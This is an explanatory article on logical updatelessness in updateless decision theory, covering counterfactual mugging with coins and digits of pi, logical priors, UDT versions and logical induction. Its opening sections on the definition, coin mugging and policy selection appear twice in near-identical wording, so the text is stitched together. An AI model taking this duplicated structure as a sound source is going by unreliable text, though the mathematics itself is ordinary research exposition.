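# Logical Updatelessness: An Unsolved Problem in the Agent Foundations Program

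## What it means not to update on a mathematical fact

Logical updatelessness is a proposed property of ideal decision-makers. An agent with this property keeps choosing by the probabilities it held before it worked out a piece of mathematics. The idea extends updateless decision theory (UDT), the computer engineer Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose what its earlier probabilities recommend for its situation, without revising them once it is in that situation. Researchers understand fairly well how such an agent would treat facts it observes, such as the result of a coin flip, but how it should treat facts it computes is an open problem.

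Much of the work on the problem comes from people at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to align smarter-than-human AI systems with human interests. "Agent foundations" is research that tries to define good reasoning and good decisions mathematically. The rationale, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, is that someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice.

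### Counterfactual mugging with a coin

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, built around a predictor named Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done after heads, and hands over $1,000 if the agent would have paid. Omega is honest and predicts well, the game takes place once, and the agent first hears of it after the toss, too late to sign a contract. (Nesov had the faces the other way round and a prize of $10,000. The smaller prize keeps the arithmetic easy.)

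Suppose someone had offered the agent, before the toss, a way to bind itself to pay. A bound agent loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 the other half:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

An agent that would refuse to pay gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. The commitment is therefore worth $450 on average, and an agent that cares about money should want to make it. But if the coin lands heads and the agent has made no commitment, the $1,000 is no longer available, because it was offered only for tails. Paying leaves the agent $100 poorer, refusing leaves its money unchanged, and there is no later round in which a reputation for paying could earn the $100 back.

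The conflict does not require a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability q, then on tails an agent who would pay collects with probability q, and one who would refuse collects through Omega's error with probability 1 − q. At these stakes, paying is the better plan whenever q is above 55 percent.

The two calculations sum over different sets of possibilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it learns the relevant facts, here one half for each face. Updating means replacing those probabilities with new ones after learning something. An agent that updates on seeing heads moves heads to 1 and tails to 0, so the $1,000 no longer counts in its calculation. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes the ordinary procedure, in which the agent multiplies the prior by how strongly each possibility predicted the data, rescales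 the results so that they add up to one, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. (Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, measured in dollars in these examples.) An updateless agent skips the multiplying and rescaling, and maximises expected utility over everything the prior allowed.

It does this by choosing among policies, which are functions that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "pay on heads, do nothing on tails" is a policy. Soares and Fallenstein give a short argument for choosing among policies instead of actions. An agent that chooses policies can always match an updating agent, because one available policy is to react to each observation exactly as the updating agent would. The updating agent sometimes does worse than the best policy, as in counterfactual mugging.

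The two standard theories of rational choice both lead an agent to refuse Omega. Under causal decision theory, the agent weighs what its action would cause, and under evidential decision theory, it weighs what its action would be evidence for. Neither kind of agent is reflectively stable, which would mean having no wish to change how it decides. The day before the toss, either would pay up to $450 to be modified so that it would hand over the $100. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent that rewrote itself would only partly fix the problem, because it would take into account only predictions still in its future and would keep losing to a predictor who had copied its source code before the rewrite.

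An agent can avoid the conflict by considering whether it is itself a simulation. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, an agent that sees heads might be that copy, so even an updating agent has a reason to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, points out that the usual analysis assumes the agent gives this possibility no weight.

A commenter on Nesov's post raised a more awkward objection, that we could just as well imagine a second being, No-mega, that rewards only agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is also $1,000, and the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Payers then expect $450 × (1 − p) and refusers expect $1,000 × p, so paying wins only while p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. I take this more as a reminder that the answer depends on the prior than as a refutation.

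## What it means not to update on a mathematical fact

Logical updatelessness is a proposed property of ideal decision-makers. An agent with this property still chooses by its earlier probabilities after working out a mathematical fact. The idea extends updateless decision theory (UDT), the computer engineer Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose what its earlier probabilities recommend for its situation, without revising them when it finds itself there. Researchers understand fairly well how such an agent would treat facts it observes, such as the result of a coin toss, but how it should treat facts it computes is an open problem.

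Much of the work on the problem comes from people at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to align smarter-than-human AI systems with human interests. "Agent foundations" is research that tries to define good reasoning and good decisions mathematically. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) justifies this approach by arguing that someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice.

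### Counterfactual mugging with a coin

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, built around a predictor named Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done after heads, and hands over $1,000 if the agent would have paid. Omega is honest and predicts well, the game takes place once, and the agent first hears of it after the toss, too late to sign a contract. (Nesov had the faces the other way round and a prize of $10,000. The smaller prize keeps the arithmetic easy.)

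Suppose someone had offered the agent, before the toss, a way to bind itself to pay. A bound agent loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 the other half:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

An agent that would refuse to pay gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Committing to pay is therefore worth $450 on average, and an agent that cares about money should want to do it. Suppose, however, that the agent has made no commitment and the coin lands heads. The $1,000 was available only on tails, so paying would just lose the agent $100, and there is no later round in which a reputation for paying could earn the money back.

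The conflict does not require a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability q, a payer collects on tails with probability q and a refuser collects by mistake with probability 1 − q. At these stakes, paying is the better plan whenever q is above 55 percent.

The two calculations sum over different sets of possibilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it learns the facts in question, here one half for each face. Updating means replacing those probabilities with new ones after learning something. An agent that updates on seeing heads moves heads to 1 and tails to 0, so the $1,000 no longer counts in its calculation. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the data, rescales the results so that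 they add up to one, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, measured in dollars in these examples. An updateless agent skips the multiplying and rescaling, and maximises expected utility over every possibility the prior allowed.

An agent can avoid updating by choosing a policy, a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "pay on heads, do nothing on tails." Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing among policies instead of among actions. One available policy is to react to each observation exactly as an updating agent would, so an agent that chooses policies can always do at least as well as the updating agent. In counterfactual mugging, the updating agent does worse than the best policy.

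Both standard theories of rational choice, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, lead an agent to refuse Omega. A causal agent weighs what its action would bring about, and an evidential agent weighs what its action would be evidence for. Neither is reflectively stable, meaning that each would want to replace its own way of deciding. Before the game begins, either agent would pay up to $450 for a modification that made it hand over the $100. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent could only partly fix this problem by rewriting itself, because it would rewrite itself to account only for predictions still in its future and would keep losing to a predictor who copied its source code before the rewrite.

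An agent that wonders whether it is real can avoid the conflict. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, then an agent that sees heads might be the copy, so even an updating agent has a reason to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, points out that the usual analysis assumes the agent gives this possibility no weight.

A commenter on Nesov's post raised a more awkward objection by imagining a second being, No-mega, that rewards only agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is also $1,000, and the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Payers then expect $450 × (1 − p) and refusers expect $1,000 × p, so paying wins only while p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. This hardly refutes the case for paying, but it shows how much the case depends on the prior, and an updateless agent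 that starts with a bad prior has no later chance to correct it.

### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

UDT comes in two main versions, and later work on the logical problem relies on the difference. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give formulas for both. Write o for an observation, a for an action, U for utility and E for an expected value under the prior; the vertical bar reads "given that", and "argmax" picks out whatever makes the expression after it largest. An updating agent that sees o chooses

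argmax over a of E[ U | the agent sees o and answers o with a ]

The rule for UDT 1.0 drops the observation from the condition:

argmax over a of E[ U | the agent answers o with a ]

The agent still knows that it has seen o, since it is looking for an answer to o in particular, but it does not discard the worlds in which it sees something else. In counterfactual mugging, "answer heads with paying" has an expected value of $450 and "answer heads with refusing" has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays.

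UDT 1.1 replaces the single action with a whole policy π:

argmax over π of E[ U | the agent's policy is π ]

The agent then looks up what π assigns to the observation in front of it.

The LessWrong wiki entry gives a simple case where UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should say $20 on both faces. But a UDT 1.0 agent chooses one answer at a time and has to guess the other. Suppose it assigns probability r to its other answer being $10, whatever it says now. Then saying $10 has an expected value of 10r dollars and saying $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − r), so it says $10 if r is above two thirds. An agent with that prior says $10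 on both faces, so its guess about its other answer turns out to be right. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies, including the two mixed ones that earn nothing, and chooses $20 on both faces.

The better rule requires the agent to compare every policy before it starts. With n possible observations and m actions for each, there are m to the power n policies. Demski and colleagues consider this unrealistic for any powerful agent, which will have to do new thinking when a situation arises.

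### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact, called a logical coin. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the logical coin is the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega has found that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the prize, again $1,000 here, but only to an agent that would pay if the digit were even. Omega did not choose the position in order to win the money.

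An agent that has not yet computed the digit is under logical uncertainty, which means it is unsure of a statement that is already mathematically settled. It can know the laws of logic and have the full source code of a program that prints digits of pi, yet still not know what the program will output. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit of pi at position 10^100, which is as fixed as the first digit, but nobody knows it.

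If the agent thinks even and odd are equally likely, committing to pay has an expected value of $450, as before. Once the agent runs the program and sees an 8, paying only loses money.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to start out uncertain about a digit of pi. Under its rules, logically equivalent statements have the same probability and every theorem has probability 1. The definition of pi implies that the 10,000th decimal digit is even, so any prior that obeys the rules gives that statement probability 1 before the agent has observed or computed anything. An agent with such a prior is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Declining to update makes no difference to this agent. Its prior already gives no weight to the world with an odd digit, so it expects paying to cost $100 and refusing to cost nothing. Logical updatelessness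 is therefore a question only for reasoners with limited computing power, whose priors give weight to possibilities that contain a hidden contradiction.

The hard version of the problem requires a single fixed digit. If Omega instead draws the position at random and asks for money whenever the digit there is even, the problem becomes the ordinary one again, and Nesov notes that the drawn number plays the same role as the coin. Even a logically omniscient agent then has a reason to pay, because Omega could have drawn a position with an odd digit.

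It also requires Omega to predict what an agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. For example, the digit at position 10,001 is 5. Suppose an agent's program computes this digit and pays if it is even. To decide whether to hand over the prize, Omega must know what the agent would do if the digit were even. Running the program unchanged doesn't help, because it will compute a 5. Nesov has Omega find where the program computes the digit's parity, substitute the opposite result, and run the rest of the program.

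Dai objected in the comments that the result of such surgery is more or less arbitrary, because it depends on how Omega's own code carries out the operation, and asked how anyone would do the same for "what would you do if 1 were even?" Omega can objectively determine what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, by giving the program that sentence and observing the result. But an agent that computes the digit for itself may have no single place in its code where the parity is stored for Omega to change. Nesov replied that knowledge of a remote digit affects little else in a mind, so the surgery is at least easier to picture there than for the parity of 1. That seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't define the surgery. Dai concluded that if a decision procedure must also be reflectively stable on problems of this kind, then no procedure qualifies.

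### What the agent cannot write down in advance

If we ignore the trouble about Omega's method and assume that Omega only ever tells agents the parity, the coin case is easy to solve in a toy model. The agent lists the possible observations and policies, scores each policy by the prior, keeps the best one, and looks up its answer when it has to act. The list of observations is short, and the modeller supplies the prior. The only other requirement is that the problem be fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks.

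With computed facts the same procedure breaks down, and the formulas for UDT do not show where. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a program that cares about how certain other programs run, the universe among them. The agent is not logically omniscient, so it cannot be certain how they will run if it gives one output or another. Dai fills the gap with a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the probabilities, and labels the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the subroutine as a function M. Given an input X, a possible output Y and a way E that all the programs might run, M returns a probability, and the agent picks the Y with the largest

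sum over all E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The formalism doesn't specify how M arrives at its probabilities. Suppose M computes for a while and runs the program for pi along the way. M now assigns probability 0 to the digit being odd, and the agent refuses Omega. The agent never updated on its input, so it has followed UDT 1.0 exactly, but it has still updated on the digit. To be logically updateless, the agent would have to use a version of M from before the computation.

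The obvious repair is to treat the results of computations like any other observation and give them rows in the table, specifying what to do if the digit is even and what to do if it is odd. This works for one digit, but k yes-or-no computations have 2^k combinations of results, so twenty of them already require about a million rows. Even if the agent has only two actions to choose from, the number of policies is 2 to the power of the number of rows.

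Scoring the table's entries is a worse problem than the table's size, since a cleverer agent might find a compact way to write it. Scoring requires decent probabilities about mathematics, which the agent gets by doing some mathematics, and it learns each result along the way. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) calls such inputs "unplanned observations", meaning data for which the agent could not or did not write a table of responses ahead of time. Planning for these too would require a still earlier stage of the agent, which has computed less and judges worse. A stage early enough to have computed nothing has a prior unaffected by any mathematical result, but it cannot work out that half of $1,000 minus half of $100 is $450, so it has no idea that paying Omega is a good policy.

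Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They treat these probabilities as market prices and set them so that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. They go a long way towards describing sensible beliefs under logical uncertainty, but Benson-Tilsen observes in *Open problem* that they leave unclear how an agent should update on computations. Before an agent learns a logical fact, it has to care about worlds where the fact is false. Afterwards it may stop caring about those worlds, and its goals then differ from the ones it had before.

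## From a forum puzzle to MIRI's research agenda, 2009 to 2015

The digit-of-pi version of counterfactual mugging came from a debate in LessWrong comments in early September 2009. Nesov argued that an updateless agent should refuse to update on its own mathematical computations as well as on its observations. Another participant could not see when that would help, and described a case where it seems to hurt.

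Suppose the agent cannot compute the digit yet but will be able to by the time Omega arrives. It plans to compute the digit, then pay if it is odd and refuse if it is even. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent, sees it compute the digit and pay, and gives it the prize. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and keeps its $100, so updating on its own arithmetic appears to give it the better outcome in both cases. With a prize of $1,000 and equal chances of odd and even, the plan has an expected value of $500, compared with $450 for always paying.

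Nesov's answer, which grew into *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, was that the prize depends on what Omega predicts the agent would do if the digit were even. Under this plan the agent would refuse, so the plan earns nothing on either parity. The plan is worth $500 against a predictor that runs the agent's program unaltered, and $0 against one that first alters the program so that it finds an even digit, so the two sides were partly arguing about different games. In the comments, Nesov recommended that an AI acting on human preferences pay, but admitted to having changed sides more than once on whether a human should.

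Dai suggested a way to pay Omega without pretending that mathematics could have come out differently. If Omega predicts by running an altered copy of the agent's program, then when an agent computes an even digit, either the digit is even, or it is odd and the agent is the altered copy. Dai's original UDT assumed that an agent knows its own source code for certain. Without that assumption, the agent remains unsure of the digit even after computing it, and pays for much the same reason that an agent in the coin version pays if it suspects it is a simulation.

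Dai had not worked out the details, and the suggestion covers only predictors that run altered copies of the agent. If Omega makes its prediction by abstract reasoning alone, there is no copy for the agent to mistake itself for. Nesov later replied that the agent is unsure what its code will do, so being unsure of a digit of pi is the same as being unsure what one's own pi program will print. Nesov conceded serious gaps in understanding how to reason under this uncertainty.

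### The argument from writing a successor

The best reason to take the puzzle seriously was reflective stability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had accepted a version of this reason for ordinary coins. He told Dai that not updating is the reflectively consistent behaviour for an agent that expects counterfactual muggings. Unless someone found a simpler algorithm with the same behaviour, he said, the updateless one might have to be kept. He still found this conclusion hard to accept.

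The logical version of the argument did not appear until March 2012, when Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, imagined an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have given a staples maximiser control of a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The paperclip agent checks the digit and finds it odd. The staples maximiser then asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over whichever universe they were given.

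The paperclip agent would indeed have agreed to the swap before it knew the digit, because swapping gave it an even chance of 10^20 paperclips and keeping control gave it an even chance of only 10^10. But the agent now knows the digit, and giving up control would leave it with no paperclips. Dai asked how far the principle should extend, since an agent that honours deals it would have made before knowing the millionth digit might also have to honour deals it would have made before knowing the first.

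Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, turned the problem into an argument about design. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) treats making a commitment as writing a successor program. An AI that cannot compute the millionth digit has to write a program P, which will face Omega with as much computing power as it needs. Whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so writing P amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that pays $1,000 if the digit is odd and costs $100 if it is even (Slepnev used a prize of $10,000). An AI that considers odd and even equally likely takes the bet, so it writes a P that pays. By the time P has to pay, it may have a proof that the digit is even, and Omega will then seem to be demanding money because 2 + 2 = 4.

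An AI is reflectively unstable if it would write such a successor but would not behave that way itself. Slepnev concluded that any AI willing to bet on digits of pi seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using after learning which statements are true. Slepnev found this startling and asked how to avoid it.

The commenter jacobt raised much the same objection as Dai had in 2009, that nobody can say what an agent would do after verifying a parity that is false. A reply proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If there is a short proof that the agent pays if the digit is even, and every proof that it refuses if the digit is even is much longer, Omega should count the agent as a payer. The rule works when the digit is hard to compute and the agent's behaviour is easy to analyse. If there is also a short proof that the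 digit is odd, assuming it is even quickly leads to a contradiction, and both conclusions have short proofs. Another commenter suggested that this may be the right result, since an agent would never have committed to pay on a "coin" as transparent as 1 = 1. Dai noted that the bargaining problem avoids some of this trouble, because one can state it without first saying how Omega evaluates impossible situations.

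Another commenter rejected the conclusion itself. In UDT, an agent learns from an observation where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it learns a digit of pi, it learns what the collection contains. On this view, the logical coin breaks an assumption behind UDT, and it seems right to keep the money. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it still has to explain why the AI should want its successor to do something else. Someone in the thread replied that a fixed logical prior looks like a good answer to "what kind of AI should I write?" but a much less obvious answer to "what decision theory should I follow?"

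### A prior over impossible worlds

Slepnev had ended by asking what a logical prior could look like. In August 2012 Benya Fallenstein, who later co-authored *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, gave a fully specified example. It uses the language of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and two finite cut-offs, N and M. Both are far too large to write out, and M is vastly larger than N.

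A "logical world" marks every sentence of arithmetic shorter than N symbols true or false, in any combination. Each world gets equal probability unless one of the first M theorems of PA shows it to be contradictory, which rules it out. The probability of a sentence is the share of remaining worlds that mark it true. Some of these worlds are also impossible, but showing that they are contradictory requires theorems beyond the first M.

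The agent runs through its policies and, for each policy π, works out

sum over physical worlds w and payoffs u of p(w) × u × P( w pays u | the agent follows π )

where p(w) is the ordinary probability of the physical world w, and P comes from the logical worlds. It then picks the policy with the highest total. This fills the gap that Dai had left for a mathematical intuition subroutine.

The formula fails if some policy has probability zero, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Fallenstein addressed this with a step called "playing chicken with the universe," in which the agent immediately follows any policy it finds it has assigned probability zero. This step is never triggered. PA proves only truths, so the true world is never eliminated. If the agent did follow the supposedly impossible policy, "the agent follows this policy" would be true in that world,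 and the policy's probability could not have been zero.

The model handles a logical coin badly, though. M is so large that the first M theorems settle any digit of pi that a physical computer could reach, including the 10,000th. Every world where that digit is odd is ruled out before the agent chooses, so it refuses Omega, as a logically omniscient agent would. Lowering M brings back those worlds, but also worlds with mistakes in the arithmetic the agent needs. Fallenstein said in the comments that a model of counterfactual mugging should keep the logical worlds but replace the equal weights with some unspecified prior that behaves sensibly on distant digits of pi.

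The equal weights had other defects. With N fixed, the probability of each sentence eventually stops changing as M grows, because PA refutes every world it can refute after some finite number of theorems. Fallenstein could not say whether the resulting values also converge as N grows. The probabilities might also depend on the notation for writing sentences. One commenter complained that the model hides the real difficulty, which is how short proofs that yield probabilities fit together with long proofs that yield certainties. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to find out what maximising expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean, an aim the model does achieve.

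### The 2013 workshop and UDT 1.5

A year later Slepnev brought the problem to a MIRI workshop and worked on it with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013) describes how the agent should respond to two offers. If Omega runs a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, the agent should pay. If someone offers a straight bet on the same digit, the agent should compute the digit and bet on the right answer. A logical prior that simply makes the agent ignorant of pi produces the right response to the mugging but not to the straight bet.

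The group began with a construction that Fallenstein and Christiano had devised for consistent theories. It starts with no axioms and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes a candidate, the process skips it; otherwise a coin toss decides whether to add the candidate or its negation. To allow theories with hidden contradictions, the group instead checked only for short proofs of inconsistency. But then the process can get stuck, because adding the candidate and adding its negation may both produce short contradictions. Going back to adjust the earlier probabilities might leave them oscillating forever.

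They next tried grading theories by quality, the chance that a theory passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A fully consistent theory scores 1. The quality of a statement is that of the best theory containing it, and A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" scores as high as A alone. This definition is too permissive, because PA counterfactually implies both "PA is consistent" and its negation. Neither statement contradicts PA, so combining either one with PA still scores 1.

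The version that Slepnev counted as a success uses random proofs. It generates proofs at random, with longer ones less likely, and discards the invalid ones. To estimate what the agent would earn by taking action a, it considers only proofs that derive a statement about the agent's payoff from the assumption "the agent takes a", and measures how often each payoff appears. Suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of appearing. A proof ten symbols shorter than its rival then appears 1,024 times as often, and its conclusion gets about 99.9 percent of the probability. The weighting is meant to minimize the influence of spurious proofs, which first simulate the agent, find that it does not take a, and then derive an arbitrary payoff from the contradiction.

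The same method works inside a theory with a hidden inconsistency, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd" when the digit is even. The agent's logical prior becomes a weighted mixture of such theories, for example with half the weight on an even digit and half on an odd one. Under that mixture, paying Omega again has an expected value of $450.

In the straight bet, the agent earns $10 for naming the parity correctly, so answering "even" or "odd" is worth $5 under the mixture. To do better, Slepnev borrowed Dai's idea of choosing which program to run next instead of which answer to give. A program that computes the digit and reports its parity is right in both the theory with an even digit and the theory with an odd one, so it is worth $10. Against Omega, a program that computes the digit and refuses to pay if it is even is worth nothing, and a program that pays regardless still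 wins. Slepnev called the algorithm UDT 1.5 because he didn't want to use a whole version number on something that might be wrong.

UDT 1.5 came closer to logical updatelessness than anything before it, but it works only with a suitable prior over theories, and the notes do not supply one. Such a prior must specify which false statements about pi get weight and how much. The method also depends on the digit being hard to compute. An inconsistent theory eventually proves every payoff, and the bad proofs stay rare only while the contradiction takes much longer to reach than the relevant facts about the agent. In a theory where the first digit of pi is even, a contradiction follows quickly, so the estimates mean little. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski 2016) later used the same algorithm with a different prior.

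### Two ways to learn a theorem

By then Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who both worked on logical uncertainty, had found a fault common to the logical priors they had studied. These priors were cleaner than the workshop's mixtures. Each gave probabilities to all the sentences that a set of axioms leaves undecided and obeyed the laws of logic in the limit, and ideally a computer could approximate it ever more closely. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski points out that there are two ways to update such a prior on a new truth, and that they give different results. One can condition on the truth in the usual way, or add it to the axioms and rebuild the prior.

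A small case shows how. Demski's own prior, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* dates to 2012, draws sentences at random and accepts each one that does not contradict those already accepted. Take two unrelated sentences, A and B, and draw only from A, not-A, B and not-B, with equal chances. With no axioms, each of the four combinations of truth values has probability ¼. Conditioning on "A or B" removes one of the four, and A holds in two of the remaining three, so its probability is 2/3. Now make "A or B" an axiom and start again. If the first draw is A, then A is true; if it is not-A, then A is false. If the first draw is B, A is still open and comes out true half the time. If it is not-B, the axiom forces A. The probability of A is now

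¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 5/8

One can hide the gap between the two priors by defining the rebuilt prior as the conditioned one, at least for a finite set of axioms. Demski thought this missed the point, because the mismatch reappears when a computer approximates the prior. The computer finds proofs and uses them to adjust the probabilities, and in every proposal Demski and Garrabrant had considered, that step looked nothing like conditioning.

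With the logical coin, an agent can learn that the digit is even from Omega's announcement, which is an observation to condition on, or by proving it while refining its prior. Under these priors, the two routes can leave the agent with different probabilities for everything else. A policy for the case where Omega announces that the digit is even therefore does not automatically cover the case where the agent proves it.

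Christiano had found the same difficulty in 2014 and called it the paradox of ignorance. Two agents share a prior and a set of axioms and want to know whether some property holds of every number. It does, but the axioms cannot prove it. Both have a machine that checks one number at a time and takes longer for larger numbers. The agent with more computing power has already proved the small cases and given them probability 1, so it learns nothing until the machine reaches the larger ones. The weaker agent has not proved the small cases, so as the machine confirms them it quickly grows confident that the property always holds. More thinking seems to have left the stronger agent worse off. Christiano saw possible solutions, such as a prior under which proving a case raises confidence as much as seeing the machine confirm it, but Demski warned that this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

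The obvious fix is to start with a prior that knows no logic and condition on each logical fact as the agent learns it. Demski works through several versions in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*. Suppose each sentence starts at probability ½, independently of the rest. When the agent discovers that φ implies a new sentence, it rules out the worlds where φ is true and the new sentence is false, which halves the odds on φ. When it discovers that a new sentence implies φ, the odds on φ double. There are infinitely many implications of both kinds, since φ implies "φ or ψ" for any ψ, and "φ and ψ" implies φ. Ten discoveries of the first kind take φ from ½ to below 0.1 percent. If nothing ever proves or refutes φ, its probability depends on the order of the proof search.

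A richer starting point is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives weight to every pattern that a computer program fed with random bits can print. Here each pattern stands for a list of truth values. No such program is guaranteed to print a complete and consistent list, and all the consistent lists together have probability zero, so conditioning on logic would mean dividing by zero. Fallenstein suggested using imaginary machines that can tell whether any program will halt. Those machines can produce consistent lists, but no real computer can approximate the resulting prior. Demski later described a compromise in which ordinary machines may correct each entry a limited number of times. This gives consistent lists some weight, but it remained unclear whether a computer could approximate the prior after conditioning.

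A follow-up post, *The Two-Update Problem: Monotonicity*, proposes a weaker condition, that adding consequences of φ to the axioms should never make φ less probable. Demski's prior meets this condition, but a rival, Worst Case Bayes, which picks probabilities to do as well as possible in the least favourable world, does not. When two sentences A and B carry most of the weight in its scoring, adding "A or B" as an axiom lowers the probability of "A and B" from about ¼ to nearly 0, even though "A and B" implies "A or B". The post's author had given up on Worst Case Bayes for this reason.

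### What the agenda papers asked for

Soares and Fallenstein described this research for outsiders in two 2014 MIRI reports. One of them, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, divides UDT into two ideas. The first is policy selection. The paper uses "updateless" only for this idea, so it means only not updating on observations. The second is that the agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its decision algorithm outputs that policy wherever the algorithm or a copy of it runs. This requires logical counterfactuals, an account of what would follow if a fixed program produced an output that it does not actually produce.

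The paper's most precise version of UDT replaces probabilities with proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each, looks for a policy π such that PA proves "if the agent's algorithm outputs π, this outcome follows". It adopts the first policy it finds. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the procedure needs an oracle to determine which proofs exist and that it cannot handle outcomes that PA cannot settle. It also misjudges simpler programs. If a program always outputs Low, PA can prove that it never outputs Medium, and therefore that if it did output Medium, the best outcome would follow. The procedure may then recommend Medium, even though this conditional is true only because its premise is false.

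Another of their examples, a game Slepnev had described, is closer to the logical coin. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human, knowing only that UDT predicts very well, writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction should cost the agent money. The agent does badly because it computes what the human will write and then chooses the best response to it, much as an agent that has computed an 8 then refuses Omega.

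*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the research programme. Its section on decision theory names two technical problems, a general theory of counterfactuals and logical counterfactuals in particular. The section on logical uncertainty names two more. "Impossible Possibilities" is the problem of how a limited reasoner can approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic, and "Logical Priors" is the problem of which priors it should use. According to the agenda, Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable prior in 2013, Will Sawin and Demski had shown that no computer could approximate it, and the alternatives from Demski and Christiano were not fully satisfactory. No one had settled what "satisfactory" meant. A companion overview listed eight properties one might want, and Eisenstat (2015), in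 *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, proposed checking which of them each known prior had.

Neither section lists logical updatelessness as a separate problem, and the agenda's standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty favors updating. Under that standard, a limited reasoner may entertain any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, provided it drops the assignment as soon as a contradiction appears. This is sensible for an agent that wants accurate beliefs about mathematics, but an agent that does this after computing an 8 loses its only reason to pay Omega. Solving the agenda's two problems about logical uncertainty would still leave open which of its successive priors an agent should use to make decisions. Benson-Tilsen later posed that question as an open problem, called thin logical priors.

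## Logical induction and the agents built on it, 2016 to 2017

In September 2016 five MIRI researchers answered much of what the agenda had asked about logical uncertainty. They described logical induction, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of arithmetic and improves those probabilities as it runs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), MIRI already had simple algorithms that picked up patterns in what is provable, such as the fact that a program never outputs both 3 and 4, and others that picked up statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. The two kinds seemed incompatible, and Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to get both abilities at once.

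### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who watches a growing list of proved statements. A slow "deductive process" produces the list, which by day n might include every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must also assign probabilities to other statements well before they are proved.

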